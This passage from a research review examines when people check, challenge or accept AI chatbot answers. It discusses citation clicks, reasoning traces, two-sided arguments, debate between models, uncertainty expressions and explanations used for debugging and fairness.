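Newer systems can supply many sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models, which the researchers had told to cite sources, gave at least one web address in 84.7 to 98.3 per cent of their answers about the news. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), four AI search engines cited an average of 7 to 15 sources per response to queries about politics, health and the environment. Neither count measures whether the sources support the answers, but a lack of links is no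 longer the main reason that people using such systems do not check the answers.

### Which answers people question

Biswas and Lin also compared what users did after answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, answer length, model or platform, and point in the conversation. In the table, 1.10 means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10 per cent higher when the answer had that feature.

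| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Invokes research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggests checking or consulting a source | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refuses part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The web-address row comes from a model with coarser adjustments, because addresses were so rare.

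These are associations, and several have obvious alternative explanations. Answers with links drew more questions and objections, perhaps because a link gives people something to dispute, or because assistants supply links on subjects where users are already doubtful. People who challenge a refusal may just want the assistant to do what they asked.

Across all the conversations, uncertainty was the only feature of an answer that clearly favoured checking over challenging or the reverse, and it favoured checking only slightly. The pattern was stronger in requests for technical help, where uncertain answers drew slightly more checks and about 14 per cent fewer challenges, relative to acceptances.

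In ShareChat, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 50 per cent higher after answers with a saved reasoning trace than after answers without one, but in WildChat it was 14 per cent lower. The two collections differ in their users, models and saved formats, so these results give designers little reason to expect that showing a trace will make people either more or less critical.

The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted the user's response better than these features did, but both sets of predictions were poor. They scored 0.59 and 0.55 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Questioning was also concentrated in particular conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. This tenth made up 14 per cent of the conversations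 that began with a request for technical help but only 5 per cent of those that began with writing. This may be because a user can run a suggested fix and find out within seconds whether it works.

### What a transcript leaves out

The saved conversations do not record clicks or searches elsewhere. If the office manager opens her contract, finds 30 September and closes the chat, she does not appear in the data, because the study left out answers that received no reply. If she finds that the assistant was right and then asks it to draft the cancellation letter, the study counts her as accepting the answer without a visible check.

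The opposite error is to count a user who types "are you sure?" as having checked the answer independently, when she has only asked the same system again. An assistant that misread the notice period once may misread it again and repeat 31 October with more confidence. If it gives a different date, she has no better way to choose between the two. The question is useful when it leads the assistant to produce something she can inspect, such as the clause.

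The model's labels add more uncertainty. One person reviewed 650 of them without seeing its decisions, and agreed with 89 per cent of the checking labels, 92 per cent of the challenging labels and 81 per cent of the accepting labels. No second reviewer tested whether people would agree on the categories, and nobody measured how many checks the model had missed. The true share of visible questioning could therefore differ from 28.7 per cent by several points. Conversations that people choose to publish may also contain more arguments with the assistant than private ones.

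### Clicks on cited sources

Browsing records show some of what transcripts leave out. The clearest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through an app they had installed. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

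When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a source in the summary on 1 per cent of visits, although 88 per cent of the summaries cited three or more sources. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They also stopped browsing altogether more often, on 26 per cent of visits compared with 16 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is far below the checking rates in the experiments by Ding and colleagues (10 per cent) and Kim and colleagues (26 per cent), perhaps because many everyday searches matter too little to be worth a click.

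Pew Research Center may also have missed some clicks, because it repeated the searches in April, after some summaries may have changed, and recorded no more than three links from each summary. People can also check a summary by opening an ordinary result or searching again. The records do not show why people did either, or whether the summary was right, so a low click rate does not measure overreliance.

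Pew's comparison between pages with and without summaries also does not isolate the effect of the summaries. Google showed summaries for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, and a question may need fewer clicks than a search for a particular website. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which 1,000 people took part for two weeks. The summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without any click. The summaries therefore probably caused at least part of the difference that Pew found.

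*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also finds that people very rarely click the cited sources. It reports the same 8 and 15 per cent for ordinary results and uses the same categories of behaviour, so it seems to analyse the same records and should not count as a second confirmation. Google's summaries and people's habits may both have changed since March 2025.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

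People might use sources more if they did not have to find the relevant sentence themselves. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that finds such sentences for questions about scientific papers. Beforehand, a language model splits each paper into individual claims that a reader could check, and a similarity search finds sentences that may support each claim. When a researcher asks a question, the model writes an answer, splits it into claims too, and matches them with claims from the papers.

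The researcher can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, which quoted passages alone cannot reveal. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

The display can be wrong too, because a model does the extraction and matching. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step on two existing datasets, it recovered 62 per cent of the reference claims in one and 88 per cent in the other. When a claim has no match, a user cannot easily tell whether the assistant made it up or the system failed to find its source.

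The study's 26 participants were NASA scientists and engineers. In each of two tasks, they had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word draft that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation interface for the other. The ordinary interface was a demanding comparison because it already let participants click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the exact source text.

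| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

PaperTrail lowered trust but did not detectably change how much of the draft people rewrote. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted greater similarity to the draft as greater reliance. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and people found the display cluttered. They had little to lose from leaving an error in a practice text, so the cost-benefit account would also predict little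 change in how much they rewrote.

However, similarity is a crude measure of reliance. If the office manager changed "31 October" to "30 September" in a long email, she would correct the only error that mattered, but her score would still be close to 1. Another person could rewrite every sentence and keep the wrong date. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edits made the texts more accurate, so PaperTrail may have helped people find errors without changing how much they edited. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

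The sample probably overstates how much people use such tools. Of the 38 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 12, for reasons that included rushing through the tasks without using the interface or giving up on its features because of delays. Those exclusions make sense for testing what the features do when people use them, but a measure of ordinary office use would need to include the people who ignore the evidence.

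### When an organisation supplies the adviser

Many people use language models through an airline, hospital or employer, and may reasonably assume that the organisation vouches for the answers. In a review of what is known about checking answers in such settings, Blanchard and colleagues note that customers and patients are usually trying to get something done. They also cite evidence that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

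Blanchard and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established that an official logo makes people check even less. Few studies directly examine organisations' own advisers, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. To test the effect of institutional authority, an experimenter could show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the organisation's name, and record what they open and what they decide.

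Organisations often rely on a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, while marketing the same tool as dependable. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Professionals do not always check answers either, even when it is their duty. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, though nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly.

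In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The decision gives organisations a reason to get their answers right instead of leaving customers to check them. It also complicates the idea of overreliance, because customers lose less by accepting a wrong answer if the company must compensate them, although they may first have to bring a claim.

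### From available evidence to evidence that people use

A source prevents an error only if it contradicts the wrong answer and someone opens it and notices the contradiction. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers, and 90 per cent of them have a source that would reveal the mistake. If people open the source 10 per cent of the time and then notice the mistake half the time, they catch 45 errors. Adding such a source to the remaining answers would raise this to 50. Getting people to open sources twice as often would instead raise it to 90, if they read just as carefully.

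These rates are invented, and no study of ordinary use has measured all three together. The click data suggest that checking often fails because people don't open the source, and PaperTrail's results suggest that a more detailed display may not be enough to fix this. Records of people at work can also reveal failures at later steps. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people used a language model for quizzes, article summaries and travel plans, with false information planted in its answers. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

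## What helps when the user cannot check the answer?

Some users cannot check an answer because they have no source or could not understand it. Suppose an assistant gives an office manager a date from the cleaning contract, but head office keeps the only copy. She has only the date and the assistant's explanation, so she cannot establish that the date is right. She can still do better than guess if wrong dates tend to come with weaker explanations than right ones, and if she can tell the difference.

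### Judging answers to hard exam questions

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to create this situation by showing high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow a solution but usually not enough to produce one. They judged whether each of eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was correct, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

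The researchers divided participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the question and the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace, like those many commercial assistants display. For the other two groups, another model wrote arguments about the answer after it was given. One group read an argument that the answer was correct, and the other read arguments for and against it.

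Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

If someone judges ten answers correct and four of them are wrong, her false trust is 40 per cent. The overreliance rate has the same numerator but divides by all the wrong answers she saw. False trust doesn't count right answers that people reject, so someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, gets zero, the best possible score. It also depends on how accurate the AI is. A person who accepts everything has a false trust of 50 per cent in this experiment, but would have 10 per cent with an AI that is right nine times in ten.

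| Participants saw the answer and... | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| the reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| a supporting argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
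| arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different accuracies, such as 53.8 per cent for the answer alone. The ones above match the acceptance rates.

### Are two-sided arguments the only ones that help?

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and supporting arguments persuade people without informing them, and that both increased false trust compared with no explanation. They conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

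Their own figures contradict the last claim, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The figures also do not support the claim about two-sided arguments, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones no more than traces did. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 6 points with the answer alone, 21 points with two-sided arguments, and 21 points with traces.

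People made different kinds of mistakes depending on the explanation. The trace led them to accept more right answers and barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Two-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers less, but reduced acceptance of wrong ones by about 7 points. Only the supporting argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, though it also led them to accept many more right ones.

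The paper's main statistical tests compare the two-sided group with each of the other groups. People who read two-sided arguments were significantly more accurate than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who read a supporting argument (p = 0.017). But they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.16) or a trace (p = 0.14). Palod and colleagues did not test the trace against the answer alone, but that test would probably have given a similar result for accuracy, since people were equally accurate with traces and two-sided arguments.

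Even the significant results are fragile. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, the estimated gain in accuracy from two-sided arguments is 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point difference in how often they accepted them is about seven judgements.

For each question, participants also said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve it. On the questions they said they could not solve, which are closest to the case of a user who cannot check, accuracy was 47 per cent with the answer alone, 51 per cent with a supporting argument, 57 per cent with either a summary or two-sided arguments, and 59 per cent with a trace. False trust on these questions was also lowest with the trace. On the questions people thought they might work out, accuracy was highest with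 two-sided arguments, perhaps because they knew enough to judge the objections. These subgroups are even smaller than the main ones, so the order could easily change in another sample.

### What the opposing argument contains

An example from Palod and colleagues suggests why two-sided arguments did not help more. In it, the AI correctly evaluates an integral. The argument for the answer goes through the calculation. The argument against it lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting the wrong sign in one step, with no claim that the AI made any of them. A reader who cannot do the calculation learns only that it is easy to get wrong.

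The same kind of warning to the office manager, such as "The notice period may have been misread", would apply equally to 30 September and 31 October. An objection that the contract requires three months' notice would be more useful, because she could ask head office about that one point.

Two-sided arguments led people to accept fewer wrong answers than traces did, but also fewer right ones, much as in Si and colleagues' experiment. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and people accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found. For every 100 answers, two-sided arguments would lead people to accept 0.7 fewer wrong answers than traces would, but to reject 6.6 more right ones. Two-sided arguments would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about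 nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a homework question.

With such an AI, people would be even more accurate if they ignored the explanations and accepted every answer. They would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent with traces and 66 per cent with two-sided arguments. The last two figures are likely to be too low, because people would probably accept more answers once they noticed how good the AI was. Still, someone who cannot check an answer may learn more from the AI's record on similar questions than from any explanation of that answer.

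### Why a trace might inform people who cannot follow it

In the trace group, 57 per cent of responses rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, the lowest share for any of the four texts. Supporting arguments had the highest share, at 83 per cent, although another model had written them without seeing how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers.

People accepted 87 per cent of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and were right about 56 per cent of them. They accepted 36 per cent of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and were right about 67 per cent of those. Finding a trace unhelpful may therefore have been a useful warning. A model may produce a longer or more confused trace when it has difficulty with a problem, and a reader could notice this without understanding the chemistry. Similarly, the office manager might become suspicious if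 the assistant's trace kept switching between two and three months' notice.

These results can be read another way. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. But if the confusion does help, a summary that removes it would be worse than the full trace. People were 57.5 per cent accurate with summaries and 60.5 per cent with traces, which fits this idea, but so small a difference could be due to chance.

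Full traces also take more effort to read. In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found DeepSeek R1's traces more mentally demanding and more frustrating than summaries or explanations of them. Few people would read such a trace to the end for an everyday question.

### Looking for mistakes in a trace

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted mistakes in a model's reasoning to see whether readers would find them. They showed each of 800 people a picture with a short description of a situation, and the model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, they had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that was not in the picture or description.

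When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69 per cent of the contradictions and 66 per cent of the invented details, but for only 39 per cent of the omissions. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of the sound reasoning, so they may have noticed even fewer of the omissions. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and in this study could find an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, a reader has to know what should have been there, and a person who cannot check the answer tends not to know that. For example, the office manager's paragraph would read just as smoothly if it left out the amendment that changed her notice period.

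Park and colleagues also report that people who agreed with the model's verdict, and trusted it more, were less likely to report an error. They see this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. It could equally mean that people who found an error sensibly lowered their trust. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each person answered all the questions about a single case.

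In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how the layout of the reasoning affects how well people find errors. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the texts. The 50 participants tried to identify the faulty step. The table shows three of the formats. A false alarm means reporting an error in a text that had none.

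| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The plan was the most popular format but one of the worst for finding errors. The formats differed a lot in how often users found the faulty step, but not much in false alarms. The false-alarm percentages fit counts of about 2 in 26 for the plain steps and 5 in 26 for the plan.

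The study provides less evidence about people who cannot check the answer. Some of the questions were school arithmetic, which most adults can work through themselves. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could have found the error by comparing them. Because every final answer was correct, the study did not test whether finding a faulty step leads people to reject a wrong answer.

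### When the user knows something the AI does not

A person who cannot check the AI's reasoning may still have information the AI lacks. The office manager might remember a colleague complaining last year that the cleaners' deadline falls "before the end of the third quarter". *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect such information.

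Their 752 participants played hiring managers who predicted whether each of 40 candidates would be hired. The true outcome depended on a formula that combined ratings for education, experience and personality, with personality counting most. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had only the education and experience ratings. In the last 20, participants also saw the personality rating, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. In every round, participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's.

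In the last 20 rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3 per cent when they also saw a short version of its reasoning, and 81.7 per cent with a long version. The new information raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by significantly less with the short version (16.2 points) and the long one (15.0 points).

Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what they alone knew. Part of the smaller gain may have another cause, because they report that seeing the reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement. That early difference does not explain the higher agreement in the last 20 rounds, which appeared even though people knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already made their own prediction. The effect is modest,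 at about 4 points, and most people still made good use of the personality rating.

### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

All these designs start with the AI's answer. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed leaving it out. Warren and colleagues describe his approach, evaluative AI, as giving evidence for and against each possible answer rather than recommending one.

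For the office manager, an evaluative assistant would list 30 September and 31 October with the evidence for and against each. Under 30 September it might note that an email from the supplier mentions three months' notice, and under 31 October that the supplier's standard terms require two. She would then decide which date is more convincing. Palod and colleagues instead tested arguments for and against a single answer that the AI had already chosen. Because the evaluative assistant recommends neither date, she can't accept a recommendation out of habit. She is also more likely to learn that a second date was plausible, and could add a third if she had reason to suspect one.

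However, this approach requires the user to read evidence about several options and know how much weight to give each item. A doctor comparing three diagnoses can do that, but someone with no medical training may just pick the option with the longest list. Leaving out an accurate AI's recommendation also removes good evidence about the answer. When Bo and colleagues withheld a model's answer but kept its supporting argument, people accepted wrong advice less often but were not significantly more accurate.

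Evaluative AI therefore seems better suited to experts who want to keep control of a decision than to users who lack the knowledge to judge it. Researchers could test this by giving experts and novices the same evidence with and without a recommendation. They would have to compare final accuracy and time taken, because rates of overreliance and underreliance are undefined when there is no advice to accept or reject.

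### Debate between models

A person who cannot find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once someone else points it out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between two AI models in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The models could read the stories and quote from them. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, so judges could rely on those being genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

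The quotations let people without access to the source check some claims. If one model claimed that a character left before the fire, a verified sentence from the story could prove it. A quotation can mislead out of context, but the other model had the whole story and could quote the next line. Suppose head office set up a debate over the office manager's contract. If one model quoted the original cancellation clause, the other could quote the amendment that replaced it. The debate would not help her if neither model had found the amendment.

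Story questions suit debate because a short quotation often settles them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a harder case, factual claims about COVID-19, with human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge discusses the question with a single model. Judges were more accurate after debates, and their final judgements correlated more strongly with the truth (0.41 versus 0.20). Judges with mainstream views benefited most.

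Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because researchers usually assign the consultant a side, so it may have to argue for an answer that it would not otherwise give. An ordinary assistant recommends the answer it rates most likely. If it is right nine times in ten, a person who follows it could well be more accurate than one who judges a debate. To show that debate helps users of such an assistant, researchers would need to compare debate with showing users the assistant's answer and confidence.

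In debates, too, researchers often assign the sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for the position they would have chosen themselves. This helps the judge reach the right answer when the models' views are mostly right. If both models share a misconception, the one assigned to the wrong answer has the advantage, and the judge gets no warning of this.

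*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges with AI judges weaker than the debaters. It found that debate led people to correct their judgements but did not do the same for the weaker models. The two debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words and wrote simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The result is encouraging for human judges, but it means an organisation could not cut the cost of judging by using a cheaper, weaker model. Debates also take time to read, and an office manager who wants one date is unlikely to read six short speeches to get it.

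### Saying how sure the AI is

An expression of uncertainty takes seconds to read and requires no knowledge of the subject, but it helps only if the AI expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and marks 30 of its answers as uncertain. If those 30 include 17 of its 20 mistakes, a user who accepts the other 70 answers and asks an expert about the rest will accept only 3 wrong answers and ask about 13 right ones. If the assistant instead marked 30 answers at random, she would accept about 14 wrong answers and ask about 24 right ones.

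Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effects of verbal uncertainty in a 2024 experiment with medical questions. When an AI search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that expressing uncertainty can reduce overreliance.

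Wording can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment on moral reasoning, Park and colleagues gave some of the texts a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Compared with a neutral tone, this lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40 per cent but did not measurably change how much they said they trusted the model, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. The researchers chose the tone at random, so it did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

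A phrase or a percentage does not show why the AI is unsure, so Warren and colleagues included explanations in their fact-checking experiment. A program first found passages where the claim and the two evidence documents agreed or conflicted. A language model then described how these passages had raised or lowered its certainty. The table compares the people who read these explanations with the other two groups. All three groups saw the certainty score.

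| | Certainty score only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

People who read about the uncertainty relied on the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, and these differences were not statistically significant. Sun's thesis reprints this study as a chapter, so the thesis is not a second test.

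Some participants said the explanations of uncertainty helped them see when to trust the system less, while others found them confusing. The windmill example shows why they could be confusing. One evidence document contained a sentence denying that a professor had said a windmill would "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation listed that sentence as a reason to think the claim false and a fragment of the same sentence as a reason to think it true. Someone without access to the document could not have discovered that the second reason was spurious.

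The certainty score may also have been hard to interpret. The AI judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true. The researchers actually calculated the score from how the model's probability was spread over the possible verdicts.

The score also could not have helped people choose between verdicts, because the researchers selected the eight claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Participants still used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the low-certainty ones, which would be sensible if the score were well calibrated. The study therefore shows that people pay attention to stated certainty, but not how much an informative score, or a good explanation of one, would help. It also could not show what people do when stated certainty is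 all they have to go on, because every participant could open the evidence.

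## When is checkability the wrong standard for an explanation?

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, but people also use explanations to repair a model, challenge a decision that went against them, or learn something the model has picked up from data. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, and 18 to debug a model. An explanation can serve either purpose without helping anyone check a particular answer.

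### Finding out what a model relies on

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained an image classifier on a biased set of photographs of huskies and wolves. It learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass. A developer who sees a heat map highlighting the snow can infer that the model will probably misjudge a husky in the snow and that she should train it on different photographs, even though the heat map doesn't show whether the animal in the picture is a wolf.

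In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues used a similar model to measure how much heat maps teach people. Online, 1,150 participants each studied 15 images, in three batches of five, along with the model's answers. Some also saw heat maps from one of six common methods. After each batch, participants predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heat maps, so they had to apply what they had learned.

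The experiments covered three practical scenarios. In the first, with the huskies and wolves, people had to discover the model's bias. In the second, they had to work out how a model distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts could not tell apart by shape. In the third, they tried to understand why a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows results for three of the six methods, averaged over the three scenarios.

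| Model's answers predicted correctly | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves, three did for the leaves, and none did for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image the model relies on, but not which features of that part. If the map highlights a fox's ears, people still do not know whether the model is responding to the ears' length, shape or colour.

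Predicting what a model will output is a poor substitute for deciding whether to accept its answer, but it is close to what developers need to do, because they have to know where the model will fail. These results are therefore good evidence that some explanations help with debugging, even when they don't show whether a particular answer is correct.

These results give weaker support to the idea that the most faithful explanation is the best one for this purpose. Colin and colleagues scored each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it marked as important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. The explanation still has to be right about the model in some respect, since a map that highlighted the wolf's face would have hidden the problem with the snow. A developer still needs to verify the explanation's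 claim about the model, rather than one of the model's answers, and she can do so by showing the model huskies in the snow.

Someone contesting a decision also needs an accurate account of the model. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because her file contains a debt she has already repaid. If the explanation gives a plausible but false reason, such as her short employment history, she will not know to correct the debt. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation can describe a model perfectly but be useless because it depends on a change people cannot make, such as to their age. Such an explanation would not help the applicant qualify for a loan, although it might help her challenge the lender for age discrimination.

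### Learning where a model fails

An explanation that can't show whether one answer is right may still help the user judge later ones. Suppose the office manager's assistant lists the contract pages it used to find each date, and after a few mistakes she notices that it never reads amendments. She couldn't have verified any one date from the list, but if 5 of her next 100 contracts have amendments, she now knows which 5 dates to check first. If she hadn't noticed the pattern, she would have to check all 100 or accept some errors.

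The husky experiment shows that such learning is possible, because people predicted new answers better after the heat maps were gone. But the task took only about five to eight minutes, and people could look back at the training images. The experiment cannot show whether someone would remember the lesson after a month, or notice when a software update had made it obsolete.

People may also learn how a model works without learning to correct it, as in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. To test the value of learning over time, researchers would need to follow people through many decisions and measure how many of the model's errors they catch, not only how well they predict its answers. They would also need a comparison group that is told only which of the model's past answers were right, because people can discover a model's weaknesses from its mistakes alone.

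### Explanations that shift errors between groups

An organisation may care about who suffers from a model's mistakes as well as how many it makes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and got six wrong. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, as the AI labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

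One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two models that used different words but gave the same recommendations for these 14 people. The researchers trained simple models so that the explanations would be faithful.

The explanations did not make people more accurate. People were right 59.5 per cent of the time without highlights, 56.9 per cent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not significant. But people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair and overrode it more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, gives the difference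 in overrides as 4.5 percentage points. The people who saw gendered words became more likely to change a woman's label from teacher to professor, whether or not she was a professor.

Without highlights, people mislabelled 41.3 per cent of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of men professors. Highlighting gendered words narrowed this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, because people made the mistake less often for women and more often for men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

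An organisation that wanted to spread errors more evenly could count the smaller gap as an improvement, even though nobody had become better at spotting mistakes. But highlights are an unreliable way to achieve this. The AI's recommendations were equally biased in all three groups, and people found them fairer when the highlighted words looked relevant. A company could therefore make biased recommendations seem fair by choosing a model that relies on words that look relevant.

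*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a more direct approach, with explanations designed to point out racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations. These explanations reduced bias in people's decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Telling people about the bias may work better than showing them words and leaving them to infer it.

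Explanations that people can check do not guarantee fairness. Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and people catch 15 of the errors about men but only 5 of those about women, because the men's records are easier to verify. The total number of errors falls from 40 to 20, but 15 of the remaining errors affect women and only 5 affect men. Researchers who care about fairness need to compare error rates between groups as well as count total errors.

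### When the AI is much better than its user

Checking can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, and a person is right 60 per cent of the time when she rejects its answer and works out her own. The AI makes one mistake per 100 answers. If she catches half of these mistakes, she gains an average of 0.3 right answers per 100. But each right answer she rejects has a 40 per cent chance of becoming wrong, so she will lower overall accuracy unless she rejects fewer than about 1 in 130 right answers.

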